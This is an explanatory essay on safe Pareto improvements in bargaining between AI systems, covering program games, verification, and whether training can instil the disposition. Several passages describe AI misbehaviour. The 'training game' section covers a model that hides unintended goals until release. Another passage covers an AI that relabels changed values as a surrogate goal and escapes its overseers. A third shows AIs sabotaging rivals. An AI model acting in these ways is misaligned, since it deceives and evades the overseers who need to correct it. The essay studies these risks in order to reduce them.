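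The guarantee prevents the worst conflicts, but the players may still lose the whole prize, since a player would also get 0 by handing the other side full control. The paper shows that no general guarantee can be much higher under its assumptions. Each player may be so confident that the other will settle for almost nothing that it offers only slightly more than the minimum. Several rounds of renegotiation don't solve this, even if every round must leave both players better off. Each may offer tiny improvements while it waits for a last round in which it expects the other to concede nearly everything.

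In plain words, the result on lists requires the following:

- The players know each other's payoffs and possible strategies, and everyone can see that the programs are binding.
- They commit independently. A player must either believe that its own choice is almost no evidence about the other's choice, or ignore such evidence.
- Each is certain that a counterpart whose program never renegotiates will treat its new program exactly as it would have treated the original.
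- Each is certain that if it adds these fallbacks to its list, the counterpart won't remove anything from its own list or add anything except outcomes from among those fallbacks.
- A player who expects to do equally well with and without a fallback includes it.
- If the shared list grows only by outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the one the rule would have chosen, the rule's new choice is also at least as good for everyone.

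Macé and colleagues call the assumptions about beliefs mild and think they could easily drop the requirement that payoffs are known. The independence requirement may be harder for AI systems to meet, because if A and B were trained similarly, A's choice may be good evidence about B's. Unpublished work at CLR suggests that the core argument doesn't depend on simultaneous commitments. DiGiovanni says this still needs a more precise check, since an agent that commits first may be able to influence the other's choice.

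The researcher Lukas Finnveden has raised a more specific objection to the certainty about fallbacks. The paper bases that certainty on the claim that a counterpart gains nothing by "punishing" an agent for adding a fallback that is no better than giving in. But a counterpart also cares about how much it loses when a high demand fails. In the earlier example, B wanted to ask for 80% once the contest had replaced the device, although the contest was worth exactly 0 to B. A note headed *Update for readers*, at the top of the online version of Macé and colleagues' article, concedes that the objection makes the argument "pretty questionable". The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but the objection removes much of the reason to believe one of them.

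The note suggests a fix, with a warning that it may not work. A would add the fallback only if B doesn't respond by bargaining harder. If B thinks there is a 70% chance that A will give in, demanding 80% without the fallback is worth only 26 to B. Asking for an even split is worth 50, so B has no reason to raise its demand. But A can apply this condition only if it can tell how B would have bargained without the fallback.

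### Checking what the counterpart would have done

An ordinary negotiator could never be sure how a counterpart would have acted in a different situation. If B demands 80%, A can observe only that demand. DiGiovanni's result therefore requires that each party can verify how the other's commitment would have responded to other commitments.

Reading a program makes this possible in two ways. A can run B's program on A's original program and then on the version that renegotiates, and compare the demands. Or A can inspect the code and see that the same piece sets the demand in both cases. Inspection covers every possible counterpart at once, whereas each run covers only one. Inspection also lets A confirm in line 1 that B's program has the right form. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* has to assume that the programs always finish running, which isn't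 trivial when each may depend on what the other would do.

Even with perfect access to B's program, A can see only how it responds, not why B chose it over a milder one. If B wrote "demand 80%" because it expected A to renegotiate, the code will look the same as if B had always wanted 80%. In the theorem's setting this doesn't undermine participation independence, because B had to choose its program without seeing A's. But A can't confirm foreknowledge independence by reading the code.

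A can establish much less about a counterpart that is a neural network. Such a network computes its answers from billions of numbers set during training. It usually has no recognizable division between an original strategy and a part that renegotiates, so A can't match it against a template. Current methods also don't let A prove that the network would make the same demand in two situations.

A could still test the network if B's developers shared a copy, or let A question one under supervision. A would describe the same dispute many times, saying in some runs that A had accepted the SPI and in others that it had refused. If the network demanded 80% in half of the runs where A refused and in 60% of the runs where A accepted, A would need nearly 400 runs of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. The result would apply only to the descriptions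 A tried. The network might also react to signs that it was being tested, or B might use different instructions in the real negotiation.

Human negotiators cannot rerun their counterparts, so these tests would give A more evidence than they have ever had. But the tests would give A only a probability, and the theorem requires certainty. How much this matters depends on the stakes. If A thinks there is a 5% chance that B raised its demand from 50% to 80% because of the SPI, and A would refuse 80%, that possibility lowers A's expected payoff by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. If there is also a 10% chance that the two sides would have clashed anyway, replacing the device with the contest raises A's expected payoff by 0.1 × 100 = 10, so A should accept despite its doubts. If the threat were less destructive, this gain would be smaller, and A could tolerate less risk that the SPI had changed B's demand.

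DiGiovanni wants to find out whether some SPIs can work without such precise checks. One candidate is for A to give its AI a surrogate goal and then let it handle the whole negotiation. Counterparts would need to confirm only that the AI really has the new goal. They wouldn't need to compare its demands across hypothetical situations, because an AI that cares about the surrogate goal has its own reasons not to provoke threats against that goal. But confirming what a neural network cares about is also an unsolved problem.

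### When a counterpart sees only the label

Another weakness of the proposed repair is that it deters B from bargaining harder only if B notices the condition A has attached to its fallback. DiGiovanni reports an objection from Finnveden and James Faville that B might base its demands on something much coarser, such as whether A uses SPIs at all.

B could have a sensible reason for ignoring the details of A's program. If B's demands depend on those details, A can choose them to lower B's demands. B is harder to manipulate if it looks only at a few broad facts, but it then treats an agent that carefully guards against exploitation the same as one that will renegotiate with anybody. If B thinks SPI users are generally soft, it may refuse to take part and demand more from all of them.

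One reply is that B has nothing to gain from this, because A's program treats a counterpart that stays out exactly as its original would have. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé find it implausible that a player would respond differently to two programs that treat it identically. The numbers partly support this view. A counterpart that stays out still faces the device, so asking for 80% is worthwhile only if the chance that A gives in is above 83%, the same threshold as against an agent unaware of SPIs.

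That reply works if the label carries no information about how A bargains. But agents that especially fear conflict may be more eager to adopt SPIs. If B thinks an ordinary agent gives in 80% of the time and an SPI user 90% of the time, B should ask ordinary agents for 50% and SPI users for 80%. This can happen only if B is unsure what kind of agent it faces. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* leaves to future work whether a player that moves first would reveal private information by choosing to renegotiate.

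Using SPIs could also suggest that an agent is stubborn. An agent that never gives in ends up in more conflicts than a timid one, so it gains more from making them less harmful. If stubborn agents adopt SPIs at least as often as timid ones, using an SPI isn't a sign of softness. Which kind of agent adopts them more often is an empirical question, and an AI would have to estimate the answer when deciding whether to reveal that it uses SPIs.

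DiGiovanni's other reply is that an agent can withhold its fallback from counterparts that bargain harder against SPI users. Those counterparts would then lose the protection that made harder bargaining attractive. This deters counterparts that hope to benefit from the fallback, even if they look only at the label, provided they know that most SPI users attach such a condition. It doesn't deter a counterpart that never wanted the fallback and expects SPI users to give in. DiGiovanni counts the objection among the open questions about the theorem.

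### Promises that outsiders can check afterwards

Some SPIs avoid much of this prediction by relying on promises about the parties' visible actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a commitment *ex post verifiable* if the other players or an outside observer can tell from how the game went whether a player kept it. They suspect that outsiders can enforce almost no other kind. They study disarmament, token games and promises that depend on what a player would originally have done.

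Disarmament means promising not to use certain actions. For example, B could dismantle its doomsday device in front of inspectors, perhaps on condition that A gives up a weapon of its own. A could verify this without reading any code. But A would still have to predict how B would bargain without the device, and B might expect to get less. So disarmament is an SPI only if it is a simple SPI or the remaining game passes the four-step test.

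A renegotiation program makes conflict less harmful but leaves the value of a successful demand unchanged, which tempts B to inflate its demands. A token game avoids this by rescaling all of a player's payoffs together, so a bold choice is worth the same risk as before. A then doesn't have to verify what B would have done, as long as B responds to its payoffs and not to the wording of the game.

Token games can't help with the successor dispute as it stands, for the same reason they can't help in ordinary Chicken without payments. An even split and an 80–20 split both use up the whole 100, so the rescaling can't change any payoff, including the device's. To make conflict less harmful, A and B would need another source of value, such as a joint project they would otherwise have passed up.

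The remaining kind of promise can handle such disputes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suppose that players can credibly reveal what they would originally have done, and can promise to act on that choice in a particular way. For example, a player might have planned to copy a public figure's strategy or follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. Once the figure acts or the paper comes out, everyone can see what the player would have done. If all players can reveal their original choices, they can agree to replace any bad outcome with a better one. An SPI then exists whenever at least one outcome they might have reached could be improved. The players also don't have to assume that people play similar games alike, since the original choices determine the result directly.

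Sometimes one player can make a safe Pareto improvement alone. In one of the paper's games, the players would originally have received payoffs of (4, 2), (1, 1), (1, 1) or (2, 4), depending on which of two actions each chose. Player 1 promises to switch to two other actions and to pick between them as she would have picked between the original two. Player 2 then does best by switching as well, and the four outcomes become (5, 3), (3, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 5). Player 2's payoff rises by exactly 1 in every case, so its reasons for preferring one action over the other stay the same. Player 2 doesn't have to commit to anything, but Player 1 must still predict that it will play the new game as it would have played the old one.

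Most negotiators have difficulty proving what they would originally have done. Sealed demands could give A and B partial proof. Cryptographic methods can fix a message in advance without revealing it, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest using them to keep token choices secret until both sides have made them. If A and B each sealed a demand before learning whether the other would take part in an SPI, anyone could later confirm that neither had raised its demand in response. But they could not tell from the seal whether B asked for 80% because it already expected A to agree.

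## Why the full disposition is unlikely to come from simple training

It is hard to know why a counterpart made its demand, and in training this is a problem both for the AI judging the offer and for whoever grades its judgement.

In simple training, developers either show a model examples of good bargaining to imitate or reward it when a grader (a person or another AI) approves of how a negotiation went. The full disposition is a stable tendency to recognize, accept and propose SPIs in disputes unlike those in training, and to refuse bad bargains that resemble SPIs. The argument that simple training is unlikely to produce this disposition has five premises. Some have published support, and the rest are reconstructed from what researchers have written about SPIs.

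| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| Whether an offer is an SPI or a trap depends on facts that its wording doesn't reveal | Published: DiGiovanni wants parties to verify how their counterparts would have acted otherwise |
| A grader who sees only the transcript can't tell which response was right | Reconstruction |
| If the grader rewards agreement or avoided conflict instead, the model learns to yield | Reconstruction |
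| Disputes with a clear right answer are scarce | Partly published: DiGiovanni expects clear mistakes to be rare |
| What a model learns from clear cases may not carry over to unfamiliar ones | Published, as a doubt about fine-tuning in general |

The conclusion is also a reconstruction.

### The same transcript can be an SPI or a trap

In the dispute over the successor, B may demand 80% because A accepted the SPI, or it may have planned to demand 80% anyway. If A refuses the demand, accepting the SPI leaves A 50 worse off in the first case and 100 better off in the second, but the transcript is the same in both cases.

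Suppose that B inflated its demand in 40% of the training disputes. Compared with always refusing the SPI, always accepting it gains A an average of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40. A model that accepted only when B hadn't inflated its demand would gain an average of 60. A grader who can't tell which demands are inflated does best by approving every acceptance, so the model learns to accept everything. If 80% of the counterparts it later meets inflate their demands, it loses an average of 20 per dispute compared with always refusing. Counterparts who knew that the model always accepts would also have more reason to inflate their demands.

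Developers can give the grader the missing facts by building the disputes themselves. In a simulated negotiation, they can write B's program and run it again with A refusing the SPI to see how B would have acted. This seriously weakens the premise about graders, but the model also needs some evidence of how B would have acted. If an honest B and one that inflates its demand look the same to the model, even perfect grading can't teach it to tell them apart. If the prompt includes proof that B's demand was fixed, the model can learn to look for such proof, but nobody can yet supply it when B is a neural network.

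Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, does not require a judgement on each transcript. Developers could reward A with its own payoff and let it learn from many simulated disputes whether accepting SPIs increases that payoff. But catastrophic clashes may be rare. Suppose ordinary deals are worth 50 to A on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and one dispute in 1,000 would end with the device. Accepting an honest SPI then raises A's average payoff by only 0.1. A statistician would need about 650,000 disputes with the SPI and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

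If the developers made one dispute in ten end in a clash, about 240 disputes of each kind would be enough. They can therefore use a simulation to make clashes common enough, but the simulated counterparts must also respond to SPIs as real ones would. If real counterparts inflate their demands more often than simulated ones, the model will have learned to accept SPIs too readily.

### Rewarding peace can teach yielding

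A grader who doesn't know what B would have done may reward something easier to see, such as reaching an agreement. But an AI that uses SPIs without changing its demands will fail to reach agreement as often as one that doesn't use them.

Suppose A insists on 50% and B backs down half the time. Otherwise, they hold the contest. A's average payoff is 25. If A always concedes to B's demand for 80%, it gets 20 but always avoids the contest. A grader who rewards avoided conflict will favour conceding, although it is worse for A. Once counterparts learn that A concedes, they can demand 90% and leave A with 10.

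If the grader rewarded lower damage instead of fewer conflicts, it would favour the contest over the device, but conceding would still score best because it causes no damage. To avoid teaching A to yield, the grader has to weigh the damage against what A gave up, which again requires knowing what A would have gotten without the SPI.

### Why clear cases are scarce

DiGiovanni thinks it is plausible that only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts will produce unambiguous failures to use or preserve SPIs. He is writing about tests, but training has a similar problem. An agent can have good reasons to refuse an SPI, so developers can't label every refusal as a mistake.

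Trainers can write cases in which the right response is clear. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) did this in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* for threats to burn money, where the model only had to give in or refuse. They warn that the desired behaviour is much harder to identify in more complicated disputes, which obstructs both fine-tuning and evaluation. Their warning gives some support to the premise about graders, although it concerns matching responses to threats rather than detecting inflated demands.

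Graders could also judge the model's reasons instead of its decision. They might not know whether B inflated its demand, but they could check whether the model considered the possibility and drew a sensible conclusion. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) take this approach to questions with no accessible right answer and no accepted method for finding one. They argue that people can evaluate arguments about such questions more reliably than answers to them, especially if they know which arguments others have already made.

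One dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique for qualities including clarity, correctness and how strongly it attacks its target. A rating took about 5 to 15 minutes even when the texts were short. Even at five minutes each, the dataset's 1,458 ratings would have taken about 120 hours. Developers could collect this many expert ratings for SPIs, but probably not enough for the very large numbers of examples that reinforcement learning often uses.

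AI graders would be cheaper, but they can approve of reasoning that only sounds right. In one example from the dataset, an argument tries to derive a moral conclusion from two premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what she believes. The moral claim enters with the assumption that all her beliefs are true. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness.

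A grader with this weakness might reward a refusal that includes a plausible discussion of B's incentives but doesn't address what B would have demanded. Cooper and colleagues found that showing models worked examples could make them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

Even if developers collected enough good examples, the model might learn too narrow a disposition. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research proposals for making advanced AI go better, warns that fine-tuning may produce a shallow fix that works only in the kinds of cases developers can test. Developers can't easily show a model the strange, high-stakes situations where humans have lost control, which are where its disposition would matter most.

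Forethought suggests looking for training methods that often produce a desired property with little targeted adjustment. As a last resort, developers could train several models under different conditions and deploy the one that does best in tests. Ten training runs would have an 89% chance of producing the property at least once if one run in five produced it, but only about a 1% chance if one run in 1,000 did. Forethought thinks a lack of spite could plausibly be common under some training methods, whereas something as complex as human values would never appear without highly targeted search or design.

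The disposition to use SPIs probably lies somewhere between these extremes. Its goal takes one sentence to state, but applying it requires judgements about payoffs, commitments and what other agents would have done.

### Why reducing spite may be easier

An agent is spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own satisfaction. Conflict is less bad for such an agent because it values the harm to its opponent. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton focus on spite in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* because agents generally try to preserve their preferences. If developers can influence whether an AI becomes spiteful, the effect may therefore last even if they fail to give the AI the goals they intended.

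Some researchers who study conflict between AIs expect coarse changes to a misaligned AI's preferences to work better than trying to shape its detailed bargaining habits. They imagine two AI systems that each guard a vault and report its contents to human overseers. The overseers repeatedly keep whichever system earns the higher reward, so each system can succeed by doing its own job well or by sabotaging the other's.

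With the same effort, a system might be able to raise its own score by 1 or lower its rival's by 3. If the overseers keep the higher scorer, sabotage improves the system's position three times as much as raising its own score does. The overseers may not know exactly what goals each system is learning, but they can predict that ranking the systems rewards harm to the rival. They can remove this pressure by judging each system by its own score instead, without deciding whether any particular act was spiteful.

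Removing a reward for harming others may be enough to keep an AI from becoming spiteful, but no comparable removal will teach an AI to recognize and accept SPIs, because that requires learning to compare two ways of bargaining.

Tests for spite resemble tests for SPI use. Macé and colleagues want AIs to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, so an evaluator has to know whether an AI punished someone to deter future harm or because it enjoyed harming them. Working on spite has the advantage that developers can reduce the pressure towards it before they have a reliable test.

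Selecting for a detailed bargaining strategy may produce a simpler disposition, as human vengefulness suggests. Humans probably became vengeful because punishing people who harm you can deter them from doing it again. But Macé and colleagues cite a review by Jackson and colleagues (2019) which found that people often don't consider deterrence when they take revenge, and may take it in ways that don't deter anyone. One explanation is that evolution selected for deterrence but produced a desire to punish. Training for SPIs could similarly produce a general liking for agreement. The comparison is only suggestive, since vengefulness may have had other causes and AI training differs greatly from evolution.

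The same work also suggests that training can fail to make a harsh punishment less excessive. If agents in training learn to avoid provoking the punishment, nobody ever carries it out, so training does nothing to moderate it. Similarly, if an AI reaches a deal in almost every training dispute, its fallback after a failed negotiation could go untested, and it gets little practice at replacing a war with something less harmful.

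Reducing spite could also backfire, because competitors may offer worse deals to an AI they think is less willing to hurt them. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because competitors may not know how spiteful the AI is.

Researchers have also begun to train models to be risk-averse, which is relevant because Macé and colleagues list risk-seeking as another preference that could make conflict more likely. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses a version of the dataset by Cooper and colleagues to compare how well models judge arguments before and after the training. Developers who tried to train models to use SPIs could make the same comparison to check whether the training had damaged the models' reasoning.

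### What happens if the model plays the training game

An AI plays the training game if it has developed goals its developers didn't intend, understands that they are training it, and behaves as they want so that it can pursue its own goals later. Macé and colleagues describe how this could happen. Early in training, a model has a loose collection of motives that help it earn rewards. Some of these motives develop into a coherent goal, and the model then works out that the best way to achieve this goal is to earn high rewards until it is released.

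After that point, further training may improve the model's performance without changing what it wants. If developers then reward it for accepting SPIs, it accepts them to earn the reward, so its behaviour in training is weak evidence of what it will do once nobody is grading it. It may still use SPIs later if they serve its own goal, but the training won't have created that disposition.

A model may develop a simple motive, such as wanting rivals to do badly, early in training. But to judge a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), it has to predict how a counterpart would act in two different situations. By the time a model can do that, it may also be able to work out that it is in training, which would leave developers little or no time to instil a careful attitude to SPIs.

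Spite interventions would require developers to predict which early motives their training will produce and how those motives will shape the final goal. Macé and colleagues aren't confident that anyone can do either. The order of training may also matter little, and a model's final goal may depend mainly on what the training rewards overall and what kinds of solutions neural networks find most easily. In that case, removing rewards for spite could still help if the model's goal reflects its training rewards and the model isn't merely pretending to pursue that goal.

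### Could training direct what the model already knows?

A capable model may already understand game theory, negotiation and people's motives from its training text, so training might not have to build SPI use from scratch, as the argument so far assumes. Developers would then only need to teach the model when to apply that knowledge. They could train it to ask what its counterpart would have done without the SPI, keep its own demands unchanged, and accept the offer if the answer is satisfactory. As models improved, they would make better judgements with the same habit, without new training examples.

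If a model already knows how to judge an SPI, the scarcity of clear cases is a much less serious problem, because a few hundred varied disputes might be enough to make it do so regularly. Oesterheld and colleagues changed GPT-3.5's response to surrogate threats with only 69 training scenarios.

Cooper and colleagues provide some support. They found that more capable models tended to be better at judging the conceptual arguments in their dataset, but letting models reason at length before answering typically didn't improve their scores. Their manuscript dates from September 2025, so newer models may do considerably better. The dataset is also not specifically about SPIs, and the researchers suspect that a model could score well by picking up on style, since the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong.

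The direct evidence on SPI reasoning is DiGiovanni's anecdotal report that models are mostly bad at it. He adds that they help with some conceptual tasks and that the number of these tasks may grow quickly. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a workflow for more systematic tests and a rough standard for which mistakes count as unambiguous.

Studies of ordinary negotiation suggest that a model can know what its counterpart wants without using this knowledge well. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The copies had to agree on ten terms, including the price, colour and warranty, and each had private priorities. In some runs, the researchers gave one or both sides a ranked summary of what the other wanted. They ran 100 negotiations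 for each arrangement and scored each side's result from 0, the point where it would walk away, to 1, its ideal deal.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the extra information, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss is less certain, at about 1.7 standard errors, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller.

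The models' written reasoning suggests that they understood their counterparts. By the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers described the seller's main priorities with an accuracy above about 0.7. The researchers had put those priorities in the prompt, so this is weak evidence of skill at prediction, but it does mean that ignorance can't explain the poor results. When a model moved its offer towards what its counterpart wanted, it typically gained little or nothing on its own priorities in return. The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

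Cosentino and colleagues then required both models to name something to concede and something to ask for in return before every offer. The deals didn't become more efficient, and when both sides knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. Similarly, training a model to write down the right questions about an SPI may make its reasoning look better without improving its decisions.

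The sellers in the experiment tended to move towards what they thought the buyers wanted, and more information gave them more ways to do so. The experiment didn't include any SPIs, but if a model did this while considering one, it would give up some of the bargaining power that the SPI was supposed to leave unchanged.

Other results suggest that separate software could help. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) simulated six parties planning a sports facility, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for all of them. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. The study ran each method 500 times.

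| How all six parties estimated the others' preferences | Runs in which everyone agreed |
|---|---|
| No separate estimate | 37% |
| The language model estimated them directly | 32% |
| A statistical model used only the offers | 56% |
| A statistical model used the offers and what the language model extracted from the conversation | 62% |

The statistical models kept a list of possible preferences for each party and updated the probability of each after every round. Asking the language model for direct estimates did worse than asking for none, although the leading party's direct estimates were almost as accurate on average as those from the best method, with an average error of 163 compared with 159. The version that used only offers had a larger error, 189, but led to many more agreements than the direct estimates, so average accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Konishi and colleagues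 suggest that their method helped because its accuracy was more even across the parties.

An AI could use similar software to estimate how a counterpart would respond to an SPI, but this method assumes that the parties are broadly honest about what they want. A counterpart trying to profit from an SPI might lie about its preferences. The method also doesn't estimate the worst deal each party would accept, which is one of the things an AI would most need to know about a counterpart.

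None of the models in these two studies is at the frontier in late 2026, and the researchers gave them instructions or tools rather than training them to bargain better. The results are compatible with the view that capable models have the necessary knowledge and that training could teach them to use it. But they are some evidence against assuming that better knowledge of a counterpart is enough to improve bargaining.

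### Would capable agents use SPIs anyway?

Developers may not need to train the disposition. An SPI leaves every party at least as well off, so a sufficiently capable agent should want to use one whatever its goals are. It would also have its own reasons to refuse traps. DiGiovanni thinks AIs will probably use SPIs by default, and adds that even a misaligned AI would have no clear incentive to sabotage SPI research, since SPIs are designed to benefit all parties.

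This reply avoids the problem of the training game, because the agent uses SPIs for its own benefit rather than to please a grader. It doesn't refute the claim that simple training is unlikely to produce the disposition, but it makes that claim matter less. Simple training might even do harm if it taught a capable agent to yield when it would otherwise have bargained well.

But an SPI needs more than one willing party. If each of two AIs has an independent 90% chance of recognizing a particular SPI, the chance that both recognize it is 81%. At 70% each, that chance falls to 49%. AIs with similar training might succeed or fail together, which would raise the chance that both recognize it, but they could also share a mistake.

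AIs also have to recognize an SPI in time. DiGiovanni points out that AIs might start using SPIs only after a conflict has broken out, even if nobody ruled them out earlier. An AI that can learn from thousands of failed purchases may not survive its first catastrophic war, so it may never get the chance to learn from one.

General capability may also fail to settle disagreements about decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. An agent's view of decision theory affects whether it treats its own decision as evidence about what a similar agent will do. DiGiovanni cites Cooper and colleagues for the claim that such views don't correct themselves. An agent that judges its theory by that theory's own standards may never find a reason to change it. If some of these views make SPIs look unattractive, the ones that early developers and AIs happen to hold could affect whether later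 AIs use SPIs.

### What the surrogate-goal experiment adds

Oesterheld and colleagues have already trained one component of the disposition by teaching a model to treat threats to burn money like ordinary threats. They could instead have made the model less willing to give in to ordinary threats, which would have given threateners a reason to switch to threats to burn money. They deliberately chose the task they expected to be harder, since responding in the same way to both kinds of threat requires more specific behaviour. Fine-tuning succeeded, which is evidence that training can sometimes produce precise bargaining behaviour.

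But the researchers had already matched the threats, so the model didn't have to discover the surrogate goal, judge whether it was safe, or work out whether a counterpart had raised its demands because of that goal.

For a stronger test, the researchers could train a model on several kinds of SPI and then offer it a kind it had never seen. Half of the offers could be traps that look like real SPIs until the model asks how the counterpart would have bargained without the SPI. They could also vary the proportion of traps between training and testing. A model that had only learned to agree would keep accepting even when most offers were traps, while a model with the full disposition would ask for the missing facts before deciding.

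## Partial versions that ask less of the model

A model that can't reliably tell an SPI from a trap may still be able to avoid ruling SPIs out, ask for help, or handle one kind of SPI that its developers have already worked out. The table lists five partial dispositions, roughly in order of how precisely the model has to behave. Developers could combine several.

| What the model does | What it no longer has to judge | Does it help if the counterpart has no such disposition? | Status |
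|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids irreversible bargaining commitments until it has considered alternatives | Whether a particular offer is an SPI | Yes, but the counterpart may commit first | DiGiovanni proposes it and plans tests |
| Consults overseers or material on SPIs before high-stakes bargaining | How SPIs work, from memory | Yes, by preventing some of the model's own mistakes | DiGiovanni proposes supplying material, with only informal evidence so far |
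| Accepts only a few known forms of SPI | Whether an unfamiliar change is safe | No, both sides must accept the same form | Extrapolation |
| Agrees to use an outside procedure | Whether two games are equivalent | No | Extrapolation from existing tools and proposals for other deals |
| Responds to one class of surrogate threats as to default threats | Whether any other kind of change is an SPI | Yes, if the threatener notices and believes it | Oesterheld and colleagues tested it with burned money |

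### Keeping the option open

SPI lock-out is an early commitment or design choice that makes a later SPI impossible or unattractive. In DiGiovanni's example, developers who haven't thought much about surrogate goals try to prevent misalignment by strictly forbidding their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, and the AI could never adopt one.

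DiGiovanni suggests an exception for cases where the new value is a surrogate goal and the AI cannot check with humans. He thinks this would let the AI still adopt surrogate goals with minimal risk of misalignment. The risk depends on who decides whether the exception applies. If the AI decides and it wants different values, it has a reason to call them a surrogate goal and to lose contact with its overseers. Even an honest AI might treat a slow reply as no reply, or choose a surrogate goal that interferes with its other goals.

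Developers could narrow the exception by approving one surrogate goal in advance, so that the AI would only have to judge whether it can reach anybody. Or they could keep the ban and train the AI beforehand to respond to surrogate threats as it responds to default threats. The ban allows this because it changes the AI's responses but not its values. Both ideas are extrapolations, and neither removes the need to decide early.

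A more general safeguard is for the model to make a habit of pausing before any bargaining step it can't undo and considering alternatives, including whether it could make the same commitment in a form that still allows an SPI. It doesn't have to know whether an SPI exists, but it does have to recognize which steps are irreversible, and some of them don't look like commitments. DiGiovanni counts changes to an agent's values or decision theory as commitments. His model of AI bargaining also includes partial commitments, such as handing future bargaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory.

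Graders can see in a transcript whether a model considered alternatives before it committed, which is much easier than working out why its counterpart made a demand. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* similarly recommends training for risk aversion because it is a broad target and easy to reward accurately. But a model could learn to write a paragraph about alternatives and then make the commitment it had already chosen.

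DiGiovanni plans to test whether models endorse commitments that could rule out SPIs, including when a user asks for one. He also wants to know whether they look for information about SPI-like mechanisms when they have good reason, enough time and the right tools. The tests would start with ordinary chats, then move to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to subagents, and then to simulated environments such as Welfare Diplomacy.

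Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead, so pausing can mean losing them. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the US and China each control 10 units of resources. Each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units while the other falls to 1. If both care about the order of magnitude of what they control, this gamble is worth as much to each as 100 units for certain. An equal split would give each 5,000. If they wait until one side has a 95% chance of winning, the gamble is worth about 6,300 units to that side, and it will refuse an equal split.

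That split isn't an SPI, since the side that would have won ends up with less. But some SPIs also depend on uncertainty. In the earlier example of replacing a war with a lottery, A has no reason to accept the lottery once it learns that it would win the war, although it would still accept a faithful simulated war. A model that pauses should therefore consider who will learn what during the delay.

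### Asking for help

A model can consult others before high-stakes bargaining without remembering what an SPI is. It only has to notice that the stakes are high and then ask its overseers or read what its developers have supplied. DiGiovanni hopes to show that models behave better when given material on SPIs to read, and suggests that AI companies could also put good material in their training data.

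He would also like to write a checklist of simple risk factors for lock-out, for use by AIs and the people supervising them. He may drop this plan if most of the risk comes from races to commit first, which a checklist would do little to slow. The checklist would also be unnecessary if having heard of SPIs were enough for people and AIs to avoid the mistakes.

DiGiovanni's informal experience with models suggests that reading about SPIs doesn't guarantee that a model will reason well about them. Reading about them may also change how a model bargains. Oesterheld and colleagues worried that explaining surrogate goals in the prompt would make a model answer like a game-theory text. A model that knew a threat was harmless might also be less inclined to give in. This is one reason their translation method keeps the explanation out of the prompt that produces the response.

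A model that reads about SPIs before it sets a demand might similarly ask for more, because it has learned that conflict could become less harmful. It could reduce this risk by setting its demand before reading about them, though nobody seems to have tested that order.

Human overseers can tell the model what its developers want, but they may know less about SPIs than it does. They may also fail to notice that an offer needs careful thought. *Humans Out of the Loop* (Himmelreich, 2026) argues that people who use decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow AI advice less when it would help most. An offer that leaves both sides better off than a war would is likely to look like an easy case.

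Himmelreich concludes that people who recognize this weakness should commit in advance to deferring to the AI. That remedy doesn't suit a model that is asking for help because its own judgement is unreliable. Overseers would do better to answer narrower questions, such as which outcomes the developers would consider worse than losing the dispute. They could also refuse to approve any irreversible commitment. Both approaches work only if overseers can reply in time, and two AIs may finish negotiating before a person has read the first message.

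### Accepting a few known forms

Developers could instead give the model a short list of SPIs to accept and have it decline everything else. The list might include a simulated war with demands unchanged, or a lottery with the same odds as the war it replaces. The model wouldn't have to search for SPIs or test whether two games are isomorphic, but it would still need to recognize when a proposal matches the list and have some assurance that the demands are unchanged.

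Software could provide part of that assurance. DiGiovanni mentions using scaffolding (ordinary code around a model) to separate an AI's basic commitments from a wrapper that renegotiates. One copy of the model could set the demand without seeing whether the counterpart has agreed to an SPI, and the wrapper could then handle the fallback. An inspector could confirm this separation by reading the code, but that would establish only participation independence, not foreknowledge independence.

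Even a form that specialists have published may contain a mistake. DiGiovanni now thinks an algorithm he co-wrote for *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* should be reworked because of Finnveden's objection to unconditional fallbacks. A model trained to treat the published version as safe would have learned the flaw too. Developers can correct a written list more easily than a trained habit, so the model should probably learn to consult the list rather than memorize it.

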